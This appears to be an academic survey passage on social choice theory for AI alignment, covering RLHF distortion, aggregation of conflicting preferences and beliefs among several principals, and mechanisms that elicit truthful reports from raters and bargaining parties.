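Standard training may fall short even when the only goal is to maximize users' average utility. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses Harsanyi's theorem to justify maximizing the sum of users' utilities, which is equivalent to maximizing the average. Gölz and colleagues use a measure called distortion to describe how far a training method can fall short of this goal. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the trained model achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means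 that users might get, on average, only half the utility they could have had.

If each rater makes a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

even with unlimited raters. With a β of 4.6, this comes to about 2.34.

Suppose 2.3% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 97.7% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The first group chooses the special answer almost every time, and the second chooses almost at random. The special answer therefore wins half its comparisons, as does every other answer, so developers can't identify it from the comparisons. Yet its average utility is 0.023, while that of each other answer is less than 0.010.

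With no limit on drift from the starting model, the distortion of standard training is above 2.34 but no more than about 5.5 for this β. With a limit, it can grow exponentially as β increases. In the example Gölz and colleagues use to prove this, raters mostly compare answers a and b with a third answer, c, which almost everyone prefers. The starting model almost never gives c, and the limit on drift keeps it that way, so training can effectively choose only between a and b. Answer b is worth nothing to almost everyone, and most people like a slightly better. But training favors b because a tiny minority loves it, and their votes give b a few more wins against c than a gets.

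In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defend the standard method as "a decent utilitarian aligner". They analyze a version that clips the rewards, and focus on the mismatch between the answers in the training data and those the model gave before tuning. The exponential example relies on an extreme mismatch of this kind, so it is better evidence against careless data collection than against reward models in general.

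Distortion is also a poor guide to how a model treats opposed groups. Suppose 60% of users value *a* at 1 and *b* at 0, and 40% value them the other way round. A model that always gives *a* has an average utility of 0.6, the highest any single policy can achieve. Its distortion is therefore 1, the best possible score, even though 40% of users get nothing. If the split is 50–50, every policy has an average utility of 0.5, so every policy has a distortion of 1. Gölz and colleagues describe high average utility as necessary but not sufficient.

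### Rewarding the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose sorting raters into groups by their choices, fitting a reward model for each group, and tuning the language model to raise the lowest expected reward among the groups. Their method uses the worse-off rule from bargaining to train a model.

If two wholly opposed groups each score their preferred answer 1 and the other 0, the model gives each answer half the time, whether the groups split 50–50 or 90–10. The exception is when a strong penalty keeps the model close to starting odds other than 50–50. With a 90–10 split, giving each answer half the time yields an average utility of 0.5, whereas always giving the majority's answer would yield 0.9.

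Training a model to help the worst-off group depends on the zero point of each group's scores, which comparisons don't reveal. Adding 1 to both of the second group's scores doesn't change any prediction about its choices, but it makes the first group appear worse off under almost every policy. The model then always gives the answer the first group prefers. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that only weighted sums of the groups' rewards, plus a constant, guarantee the same best policy for every set of rewards consistent with the preference data. Developers who want to help the worst-off group therefore need more information, such as ratings on a common scale.

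Methods that train for the worst-off group need enough raters from that group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that as the minority's share of the data shrinks, these methods produce answers that the minority likes less. It proposes learning features that the groups share, so that data from the majority can improve the estimates for the minority.

### Training towards an equilibrium

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the scores with a zero-sum game between two language models. Both answer the same prompt, and each is trained to give the answer that a random rater would prefer. The goal of training is an equilibrium, where the model's answers win at least half the time on average against those of any rival. Those rivals include the model with the highest average utility, so the trained model's average utility can't be too far below that maximum. Gölz and colleagues use this to prove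 that the method achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee, 2.34 for a β of 4.6.

The method does not protect a minority from a completely opposed majority. If 51% of raters always prefer a, then a beats every alternative, and without a penalty the equilibrium is to give a every time. A penalty for moving away from the starting model reduces the majority's advantage. With a 60–40 split, equal starting odds and a penalty strength of 0.1, the model gives a about 73% of the time. At 50–50 every policy ties, so the penalty keeps the model where it started. Without the penalty, the method requires a mix of answers only when majorities form a cycle, as in the three-way cycle above, where the equilibrium gives each option a third of the time.

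### Separate rewards and separate answers

If developers know which group a user belongs to, the model can answer each group differently. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example in which two equally common groups have opposite preferences between two answers. Any single policy has an average utility of 0.5, but giving each group its preferred answer raises the average to 1.

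Users belong to several groups at once, such as an age group and a country, but can get only one answer at a time. Training separately for every combination of groups would leave too little data for each. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm trains one model that takes a user's group memberships into account. With enough data, it guarantees every group the same bound that equilibrium training guarantees the whole population. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. For the group that fared worst, the average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary equilibrium training.

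Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated three groups of 20 raters, who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model predicted their choices correctly 46.9% of the time, which is worse than chance. Separate reward models for three clusters of raters raised this to 67.9% and reduced the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. This is weak evidence about minorities, because the groups were the same size and the researchers did not use the reward models to tune a language model.

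Separate answers work well for wholly opposed groups if each person's answer affects only that person. One user can have a short summary and another a long one. But a car's buyer and seller must settle on one price, as two countries must on one border, so giving them separate answers just means the AI advises each side against the other. Even for private questions, Halpern and colleagues warn that personalization can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe.

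### Giving several views in one answer

A model can also present more than one group's answer. Conitzer and colleagues suggest using voting rules to select several answers, say three, and combining them into one list. Halpern and colleagues describe other methods, including writing a consensus statement and picking one of several trained models at random for each reply. If the groups split 60–40, the random method could give the majority's answer 60% of the time.

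On a contested question, listing both views lets each group see its own represented, and an undecided reader may learn more from the list than from either answer alone. The groups can still disagree about which view comes first and how much space each gets. If each group mainly wants to keep the other's view out, the list is only a compromise between them, and any change that pleases one group displeases the other.

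Developers may also have to require the list, because training on comparisons may not select it. If each group ranks the list between its own answer and the other group's, and raters always choose the answer they prefer, the list is in the same position as the compromise in the earlier example. With a 60–40 split, both standard training and equilibrium training select the majority's answer.

A consensus statement has the opposite weakness, because two wholly opposed groups may agree only on a sentence too vague to answer the question. When the AI has to act, for example by setting a price or choosing a route, neither a list nor a vague statement specifies which action to take.

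## Handling parties who hold different beliefs

Even wholly opposed parties can agree on a plan if they disagree about the facts. Suppose the car's buyer and seller have agreed to trade, so only the price is in dispute. The seller is 70% sure it will rain on Saturday, and the buyer is 70% sure it won't. The AI proposes a price of $14,000 if it rains and $12,000 if it stays dry. The seller expects to receive 0.7 × 14,000 + 0.3 × 12,000 = $13,400 on average, and the buyer expects to pay $12,600. Both prefer this to a flat $13,000, although the weather has nothing to do with the car.

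Wholly opposed parties never prefer the same lottery when they agree on its odds, but they can when they disagree. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that the usual technical argument for aligning AI with people's combined preferences also assumes shared beliefs, because it relies on Harsanyi's theorem.

### A duel that both men want

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give a grimmer example. Two gentlemen have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, and either can still back out. Each assigns 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which means dying. If each is 85% sure he will win, each expects

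0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = +0.10

from fighting, so both prefer the duel. At even odds, each would expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, and both would stay at home. No single estimate of the odds could make both want to fight, because each man needs a better than five-in-six chance of winning.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, uses the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. He imagines a poor country deciding whether to accept a bridge to a fast-growing neighbor. One group wants the bridge because it expects foreign goods and people to end the country's old way of life. Everyone else wants it because they expect a little extra convenience and no threat to that way of life, so at least one group must be wrong about what the bridge will do.

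Spurious unanimity can also lead an AI to favor war. If both states in the territory dispute are certain they will win, an AI that followed every shared preference would rank war above an even split.

### Why one set of odds and weights fails

An AI could try to treat the duelists evenly by averaging their beliefs and their utilities. It would then estimate that each man has a 50% chance of winning and put the value of the duel at −2, so it would reject a duel that both men want.

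Choosing other odds and weights doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the AI adopts the first man's estimate. The expected utility of the duel is then +0.10 for him and 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × (−5) = −4.10 for his opponent, so the AI approves the duel only if it gives the first man more than 41 times the second's weight. Any estimate between those of the two men requires a ratio at least this lopsided, in favor of one man or the other. Approving other wagers that both men would accept requires ever larger ratios, without limit, until the AI has one man's beliefs and gives his utilities all the weight.

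In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered procedures that base a group's beliefs only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values. They proved that if such a procedure respects beliefs that all members share and guarantees Pareto-optimal decisions, its method for combining beliefs must be dictatorial.

In 1995, Mongin proved a related theorem about a group that maximizes expected utility and follows the rule of preferring whatever all its members prefer. If the members' beliefs and values differ enough, either the group's probabilities or its utilities must be those of a single member. Under a stronger version of the rule, the group can have no consistent preferences. According to Mongin, most writers respond by keeping expected utility and giving up the rule.

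The difficulty remains when beliefs are vaguer. Suppose one company puts a product's chance of success between 50% and 70%, and its partner says 60% to 80%. Earlier work found that a planner can respect every shared preference and still give both companies some weight, provided the ranges overlap. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, allows some values in a range to be more plausible than others, and finds that overlap is then not enough. If one company thinks 64% is most plausible and the other thinks 66%, a planner that respects every shared preference must give one of the companies no weight. The proof assumes that each party cares about something the others are indifferent to, so it applies to partly opposed parties but not to two wholly opposed ones.

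Parties can reach spurious unanimity even when they hold identical ranges of probabilities, as Kurata and Nakamura (2025) explain in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*. Ann and Bob are politicians considering a reform whose effects depend on international events. If events go one way, the reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70, and if they go the other way, the numbers are reversed. Both think the chance of the first case could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. At 80%, Ann expects 10 from the reform, and at 20%, Bob does. So neither will judge the status quo, worth 0 to each, to be at least as good as the reform. A planner who treated their shared hesitation as binding couldn't make that judgment either, even though the reform lowers their combined payoff by 40 in either case. Kurata and Nakamura suggest following such shared judgments only when the parties want the same outcomes.

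### A bet on the color of a cake

Critch and Russell assume that the principals will choose a policy that is Pareto-optimal when each principal judges it by their own beliefs, and ask how the AI must then behave.

In their example, Alice and Bob again value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Neither cares about the cake's color, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. A robot will look at the cake and then divide it. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet on the color.

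A robot that looks at the cake and then maximizes a sum with fixed weights can't carry out this bet. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, its options score:

- **All to Alice:** 30r
- **Split:** 20
- **All to Bob:** 30(1 − r)

None of these scores depends on the color. The robot always gives Alice the whole cake if r is above 2/3, gives it to Bob if r is below 1/3, and splits it in between. At exactly 2/3, giving Alice everything ties with splitting. The robot could use the color to break the tie, but Bob would still never get more than half. Likewise, Alice would never get more than half at exactly 1/3.

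### How the weights change

To carry out bets like this, the AI has to multiply each party's weight by the probability that the party gave to what the AI has observed. Critch and Russell proved that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some starting weights w_A and w_B, the AI always chooses the action that maximizes

w_A × P_A × E_A + w_B × P_B × E_B.

P_A is the probability, under party A's original beliefs, of everything the AI has observed so far, given the AI's actions. E_A is A's expected utility under those beliefs after they are updated on the observations. P_B and E_B are the same quantities for party B.

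The formula above follows from the choice the parties face at the start. A Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum of the value each party expects from it. Each party's expected value is an average over the possible observations, using that party's own probabilities. Grouping the terms by observation gives the formula.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets the cake. If both had given red the same probability, their weights would have stayed in the same ratio, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

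A milder disagreement may not lead to a bet. If Alice is only 60% sure of red and Bob is only 60% sure of green, the weights after a red cake are 0.6 and 0.4. Giving Alice the whole cake has a weighted utility of 18 and splitting it has 20, so the robot splits it. Alice and Bob also prefer splitting at the start, since the bet would give each an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18. Each would prefer the bet only if they were more than two-thirds sure, because the second half of the cake is worth half as much to them as the first.

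Small disagreements matter more for an AI that makes decisions over a long period. Suppose Alice thinks an event has a 60% chance of happening each day, independently of other days, and Bob thinks the chance is 50%. If it happens on 60 of the first 100 days, Alice's weight grows to about 7.5 times Bob's. If it happens on 300 of the first 500, her weight is more than 23,000 times his. Bob's forecasts were only slightly worse, but the AI now acts almost entirely for Alice wherever their interests conflict.

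### When one side loses the bet

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell tested an AI that follows this rule. The AI moved across a simulated frozen lake, a grid with one goal for each of two principals. The first principal believed every move would succeed, while the second believed each move had a 20% chance of sending the AI to the wrong square.

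In one run, every move succeeded. The AI headed for the second principal's goal at first, but after eight moves it turned towards the first principal's goal. By then, the second principal's weight relative to the first's had fallen to 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of its original value. In another run, the AI slipped on its first move. The first principal had thought slipping was impossible, so that principal's weight fell to zero permanently.

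Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing principal would expect at each step. In the first run, the second principal's expectations stayed high until the AI changed direction, then dropped sharply. The researchers warn that such parties "may be tempted to end cooperation". Bob has the same temptation once he sees a red cake, because the robot is about to give him nothing and a split would give him 20. If two nations share a powerful AI, the loser may have much more at stake and better means of interfering. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts help only if the principals still uphold them after the bets are settled.

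Designers can reduce the loser's temptation to switch off the AI by limiting how much it can take from them. Suppose Alice and Bob are each 90% sure of winning, and each values a quarter of the cake at 12 and three-quarters at 26. If the winner gets three-quarters and the loser a quarter, each expects 0.9 × 26 + 0.1 × 12 = 24.6. That is less than the 27 they expect from a bet for the whole cake, but more than the 20 from an even split. If Bob could get 8 by switching off the AI and arguing over the cake, he would accept losing the smaller bet, which leaves him with 12, but not the larger one, which leaves him with nothing.

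A policy can offer each party at least as much as its fallback at the start and still later leave the loser better off breaking the agreement. Designers would therefore need to compare each party's prospects with its fallback after every possible observation, as well as at the start.

### Knowing each other's beliefs and still disagreeing

The theorem assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs when they create the AI and still disagree. Critch and Russell call this assumption critical, because people often learn something from the fact that someone else disagrees.

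Suppose Alice and Bob both started at 50–50, and each found a different clue to the cake's color. Alice's clue favors red by nine to one, and Bob's favors green by nine to one. If the clues are independent and Alice and Bob share them, the evidence cancels out and both return to 50–50. The bet is then worth only 15 to each, so they prefer to split the cake. An AI that settled the bet without letting them compare clues would give both a worse deal than the one they would choose if they knew both clues.

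Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people can't knowingly disagree about a probability if they started with the same beliefs and differ only in what they have learned since. "Knowingly" here means that each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Disagreements that meet Critch and Russell's assumption must therefore come from different starting beliefs or faulty reasoning, rather than from different evidence such as Alice's and Bob's clues.

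Critch suggests that a party might give up some of its weight in exchange for information, but leaves the procedure for future work. A reviewer for the NIPS conference (2018) objected that the principals might be unable or unwilling to describe their beliefs precisely enough for the method to work. The reviewer also doubted that people would insist on a Pareto-optimal policy, since they often prefer a fairer one.

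### Should the AI honor the bet?

The main argument for honoring the bet is that both parties chose it. If Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and understand the risk, an AI that refuses overrules both of its principals. Each also expects only 20 from that AI instead of 27, which gives them more reason to build competing systems.

The argument against honoring the bet is that the expected gains can't all be real. Alice and Bob each expect 27, or 54 together, but no division of the cake gives them more than 40 in total. Whatever the true chance of a red cake, the bet gives them 30 in total, 10 less than the split.

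Mongin argues that a decision-maker acting for a group needs reasons for its choices, and that a preference isn't a reason by itself. When members agree on an option for conflicting reasons, their agreement doesn't oblige the decision-maker to choose it or to reject it. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler similarly argue only that society can't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place.

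These arguments are strongest for an AI that makes decisions for the public, like the planner of the bridge. Alice and Bob's robot is more like someone they asked to hold the stakes. Critch and Russell compare it to the arbiter of a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Most people would accept an arbiter who pays out such a bet, but not one who helps organize a duel. An AI has more reason to refuse when the loss would be severe or irreversible, when outsiders would suffer, or when the loser could wreck the agreement.

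### Respecting agreement only when the odds are shared

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler propose a weaker rule, the restricted Pareto condition. It requires the AI to be indifferent between two options only when all the parties are indifferent between them and agree on the probabilities of each option's outcomes. The rule doesn't apply to the duel because the men disagree about who will win.

They proved that the condition holds exactly when the AI's utility function is a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, plus a constant, and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs, with weights that add up to one. Stronger conditions rule out negative weights. With equal weights, the robot assigns a 50% chance to the cake being red. It expects the bet to give Alice and Bob 15 each, so it splits the cake. It also rejects the duel under the same rule. The AI can use fixed weights throughout, and neither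 party loses influence because of a bad forecast.

Averaging beliefs has its own problems. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, object that people may agree on the odds only because each lacks information that another has. Mongin gives the example of an urn in which, say, 10% of the balls are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each then estimates the chance that the number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even.

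Suppose both parties draw white. Each thinks there is a 90% chance that the other drew black, which would make the number of black draws one, so each puts the chance of an even number at 10%. An AI that averages their estimates also gets 10%. But anyone who drew black would have said 90%, so the AI should infer that both drew white and the number is certainly even.

An average of the parties' beliefs can also depend on when the AI calculates it. Suppose a fault has three possible causes, to which Alice gives probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and Bob gives 10%, 10% and 80%. A test then rules out the third cause. If the AI averages their beliefs before taking the test into account, it puts the chance of the first cause at 82%. If Alice and Bob each update on the test first, the average is 69%.

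*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) avoids this inconsistency by averaging beliefs geometrically, while still combining values in a weighted sum. With equal weights, the AI multiplies Alice's and Bob's probabilities for each cause, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to one. It gets 74% in either order. This still doesn't solve the urn problem, because the geometric average of 10% and 10% is also 10%.

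Pivato and Tchouante see no reason for one theorem to settle both how much weight each party's interests deserve, which is an ethical question, and what the AI should believe, which is a question about evidence. Their condition uses only events on which people with very different beliefs nearly agree, such as the spin of a roulette wheel. If the AI follows the parties' shared preferences about gambles on such events, it must use a weighted sum of their utilities, but the condition does not determine its beliefs. Designers could then base the AI's forecasts on the best available evidence. This seems better than averaging the parties' beliefs when good evidence exists, although a party that distrusts the forecasts may refuse to use the AI.

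### Checking whether an agreement is a bet

Many worthwhile deals involve some disagreement about the odds, so an AI that ignored all such deals would miss real gains. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, offer a less restrictive test. The AI should endorse a change only if everyone affected prefers it, and if there is a single belief under which they would all still prefer it, even if none of them holds that belief.

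Two trades can have identical mathematics even though one arises from different tastes and the other from different beliefs. In the first, two people each have an apple and a banana. One prefers apples and the other prefers bananas, so they swap. In the second, two people each stake a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. One thinks the chance is two-thirds and the other thinks it is one-third. Both people in each trade expect to gain, but only the swap passes the test of whether a single set of beliefs could make the trade attractive to both. No single estimate of the chance would make both sides of the bet attractive.

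Two parties can disagree sharply and still make a deal that doesn't depend on their disagreement. Agnes has an idea for a company that would earn $10 million if it succeeded and lose the initial $1 million if it failed. She puts its chance of success at 90% but won't risk her own money. Barry thinks the chance is only 30%, but he doesn't mind risk and offers to invest the $1 million for half the profit. His expected gain is 0.3 × $5 million − 0.7 × $1 million = $800,000. Both would still want the deal if they agreed that the chance was 30%.

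The duel fails because the first man's chance of winning would have to be above five-sixths to satisfy him and below one-sixth to satisfy his opponent. The war between two confident states fails as an alternative to an even split because each state would need a better than 60% chance of winning, which they cannot both have. The cake bet fails as an alternative to splitting the cake because the chance of red would have to be above two-thirds to satisfy Alice and below one-third to satisfy Bob.

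An AI can run this test without knowing what the parties believe, provided it knows their utilities and that they want the change. But the test doesn't rank every pair of options, so the AI still needs another rule to choose between deals that pass. It also doesn't help wholly opposed parties. Under any single belief, whatever raises one party's expected utility lowers the other's, so any change they both prefer is a bet, like the car price that depends on Saturday's weather.

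Parties who want to bet anyway can keep the bet separate from the AI's objective. Alice and Bob could bet $10 with each other on the cake's color and have the robot split the cake whatever its color. The loser would lose $10 but would still get half the cake, and the robot would still give both of them the same weight.

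## Getting truthful reports from opposed parties

Every rule for choosing a compromise depends on what the parties want, and often only the parties know that. In the car sale, an AI that sets the price halfway between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum picks $13,000 if both are honest. If the seller claims a minimum of $13,800, the price rises to $13,900. But if the buyer also lies, claiming a maximum of $12,200, the AI finds no price that both say they would accept, and they lose a deal worth $2,000 to them combined.

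### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

A better rule can't always remove the temptation to lie. Suppose two companies rank three cities for a joint factory. Company A ranks them Lyon, Milan, Porto, and company B ranks them Milan, Lyon, Porto. The AI gives each first choice 2 points and each second choice 1, and breaks ties alphabetically. Lyon and Milan both get 3 points, so the factory goes to Lyon. If B instead pretends to prefer Porto to Lyon, Milan gets 3 points and Lyon only 2, so B gets its first choice.

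In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that this problem is nearly universal. Their result covers any rule that picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance. If people may hold any ranking and at least three options can win, then either one person is a dictator, whose favorite always wins, or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting.

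The theorem no longer applies if designers give up one of its conditions. With only two options, nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. The AI can also pick a party at random and follow its wishes, which gives that party no reason to lie.

An AI can also get truthful reports if people's preferences are limited to certain kinds. Suppose three people who share an office want it at 19, 21 and 24 degrees, and each is less happy the further the temperature is from their ideal. If the AI uses the average request, the third person can get 24 degrees by asking for 32. If it uses the middle request, 21, nobody can gain by exaggerating. With two people, designers can add a fixed third number, such as 21, and again use the middle one.

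That method doesn't help when two parties are wholly opposed on a price. The seller always names the highest price allowed and the buyer the lowest, so the result is always the fixed number and the AI learns nothing.

### When words carry no usable information

No other way of combining reports from wholly opposed parties works better. Suppose the buyer and seller have agreed to trade, and a fair price depends on whether a mechanic rebuilt the engine. Both know the answer, but neither can prove it. Whether or not the engine was rebuilt, the seller wants a higher price and the buyer wants a lower one.

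Whatever rule the AI uses to turn their statements into a price, the two are playing a zero-sum game, with the same statements available and the same payoffs whether or not the engine is new. By the minimax theorem, that game has a single value. If both play well, the average price is therefore the same in either case, so the AI can't make it depend on the truth. (This assumes that neither minds risk or lying as such, and that the fact doesn't change what either wants.)

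The same is true when an AI acts for one side and listens to the other. If the AI plays well, listening can't leave it worse off, because it can always ignore the other side's messages. But listening can't leave it better off either, because the other side can always choose its messages without regard to the truth, as a penalty kicker can when the goalkeeper asks where the ball will go.

Reports can convey some information when interests overlap. Suppose a shared AI allots laboratory time to a team whose project needs anywhere from 0 to 100 hours, with every figure equally likely. The AI's objective is to allot exactly what the project needs. The team wants 10 hours more than that, and dislikes going over its preferred amount as much as falling short by the same number of hours. If the AI allotted whatever the team requested, the team would add 10 hours to its request. If the AI then subtracted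 10, the team would add 20.

The AI can get truthful answers by asking a vaguer question, such as whether the project is short (under 30 hours) or long. It then allots the average need in each group, which is 15 hours for short projects and 65 for long ones. A team that needs 20 hours wants 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully answers "short". A team that needs 40 wants 50, which is closer to 65, so it truthfully answers "long". If the team wanted only 5 extra hours instead of 10, the AI could use three categories. If it wanted 25 or more, even two categories would fail, because every team would answer "long".

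### Trading when neither side knows the other's limit

A buyer and a seller also have overlapping interests, because both lose if a worthwhile sale falls through. A buyer who understates what a car is worth to him may get a lower price, but he risks losing the car. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) worked out how far this risk can motivate buyers and sellers to report honestly.

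Suppose an item is worth s to the seller and b to the buyer. Each value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, independently of the other, and each party knows only its own. An AI given both values would arrange a sale whenever b is greater than s. That happens half the time, with an average gap of 1/3 between the values, so the expected gain is 1/6.

An AI that has to ask the parties for their values must give them a reason to answer truthfully. A buyer with value b can always understate it slightly. To remove the incentive to do so, his expected gain must rise with b at a rate equal to his chance of getting the item. If every worthwhile sale goes ahead, that chance is b, so he must expect to gain at least b²/2. Averaged over all buyers, this minimum is 1/6, and by the same reasoning the seller's is also 1/6. Together they need at least 1/3, but their trades create only 1/6 on average,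 so someone else would have to supply at least another 1/6.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no method of bargaining can secure every worthwhile trade without outside money when the two sides' possible values are spread continuously over overlapping ranges and either side can refuse to take part.

Without a subsidy, the AI has to turn down some good trades. In this example, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the average gap between the two values in completed trades must be at least 1/2. If the AI allows a trade only when the gap is at least t, the average gap is (1 + 2t)/3, which reaches 1/2 when t is 1/4. The expected gain is then

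∫ d(1 − d) dd, from d = 1/4 to d = 1, which equals 9/64,

where d is the gap. This is about 84% of the 1/6 available with full information. The AI blocks 44% of worthwhile trades, but they are the ones with the least to gain.

The parties can reach the same result with sealed bids. Each names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, a seller who values the item at s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4, and a buyer who values it at b offers 2b/3 + 1/12. If the item is worth 0.3 to the seller and 0.5 to the buyer, the seller asks for 0.45 and the buyer offers about 0.42, so they miss a trade worth 0.2.

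An AI can make honesty safe by doing this shading for them. It asks for their true values, calculates what each would have bid, and applies the sealed-bid rule to those bids. Anyone who could gain by lying to the AI could also have gained by bidding differently in the original game, which is impossible in equilibrium. Economists call this the revelation principle. Because of it, designers looking for the best bargaining method only need to consider those in which no one gains by lying.

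If the seller in this example honestly reports a value of 0.3 and the buyer honestly reports 0.5, both would gain from a trade, but the AI must still refuse to arrange one. If it proposed a price of 0.4, later buyers and sellers would learn that exaggerating would rarely lose them the deal. An AI trained to be as helpful as possible in each conversation could easily make this mistake.

Some sales avoid this loss. If the AI already knows that the seller would accept $12,500 and the buyer would pay $13,500, it can propose $13,000 without asking either of them. Even when there is a loss, the best honest method always secures at least half of the full-information gains if the buyer's and seller's values are independent, as Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*. For some distributions of values, it can do almost no better than half.

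### Learning from what people do

An AI can watch how people act when their choices affect them, instead of asking them what they want. In an assistance game, a robot acts for one person whose preferences it doesn't know at first. The two share a goal, so the person has no reason to mislead the robot. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to several people who may want different things.

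In the version they analyze most closely, people first act for themselves and keep whatever rewards they earn. The robot infers their preferences from those actions and then tries to maximize the sum of everyone's rewards. Each person therefore chooses an action to maximize

β × (reward from own action) + (expected reward from the robot's action),

where β is how much the person's own action matters compared with the robot's.

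Suppose Ana and two colleagues each use one of three software tools. The robot will then install the most popular one for the whole office, choosing at random if there is a tie. Ana values the tools at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. One colleague uses the second tool and the other uses the third. If Ana uses her favorite, all three tie and she gets 1/3 on average. If she uses the second tool, it wins and she gets 0.4, so pretending to prefer it gains her about 0.07.

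But Ana also has to work with the tool she picks, and she loses 0.1 × β by using the second one. If β is 1, she would lose more by lying than she would gain, so she uses her favorite. If β is 0, which amounts to an ordinary vote, she lies. For three people and three options, Fickinger and colleagues calculated the share of possible preferences that would give someone a reason to lie in some situation. It falls from 1/3 when β is 0 to 1/9 when β is 1.

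They call an arrangement "collegial" if people earn a large enough share of their rewards through their own actions. Suppose all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M. Anyone who passes up their best action loses at least β and can gain at most M by influencing the robot. If β is greater than M, everyone does best by being honest, whatever rule the robot uses to combine their preferences. If rewards needn't be whole numbers, β must exceed M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and a lower one.

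These conditions are demanding. In an earlier paper on such games, by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), people take many turns before the robot acts once, following the majority. If rewards are at most 1 and everyone's favorite beats their second choice by more than 0.1, the proof requires each person to take more than 20 turns. That may be realistic for colleagues trying out software, but it is much less so for two nations sharing a powerful AI, because the AI's decisions could matter far more than anything the nations did while it was watching.

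Honest actions can also reveal too little. Suppose two people value three options at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). The middle option has the highest total, but neither person would choose it, so the robot never learns that it is a good compromise. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues suggest letting people take turns and rewarding them only for actions they haven't taken before. People then choose options in order of preference, and the robot learns their full rankings.

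Microsoft's chatbot Tay shows what can happen when people face no consequences for sending false signals. Tay learned from conversations with Twitter users in 2016, and in less than a day pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where they face consequences for such remarks.

Even perfect honesty doesn't create a compromise between wholly opposed people, because the robot still maximizes a sum.

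### Training on ratings from strategic raters

People who rate a language model's answers usually lose nothing by giving a false rating. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that raters may act strategically once they understand how developers combine their ratings.

An example adapted from *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) has two raters, one who cares only about detail and another who cares only about humor. Answer a scores 0.5 on both. Answer b scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on humor. A model trained to maximize the sum of the raters' rewards gives answer a, which is worth 0.5 to each. If the first rater pretends to dislike humor as much as she likes detail, the two raters' views on humor cancel out, and the model gives answer b, which is worth 0.75 to her and nothing to the other rater.

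Training for the worst-off rater doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. The first rater can pretend to dislike humor so that she appears to be the rater worst served by answer a.

Even raters with mild preferences have a reason to exaggerate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model trained in the standard way, without a penalty for drift, in effect answers each question by copying a randomly chosen rater. A rater who would honestly pick answer A 60% of the time can make the model give A more often by picking it every time. If all raters do this, their ratings no longer show who cares most.

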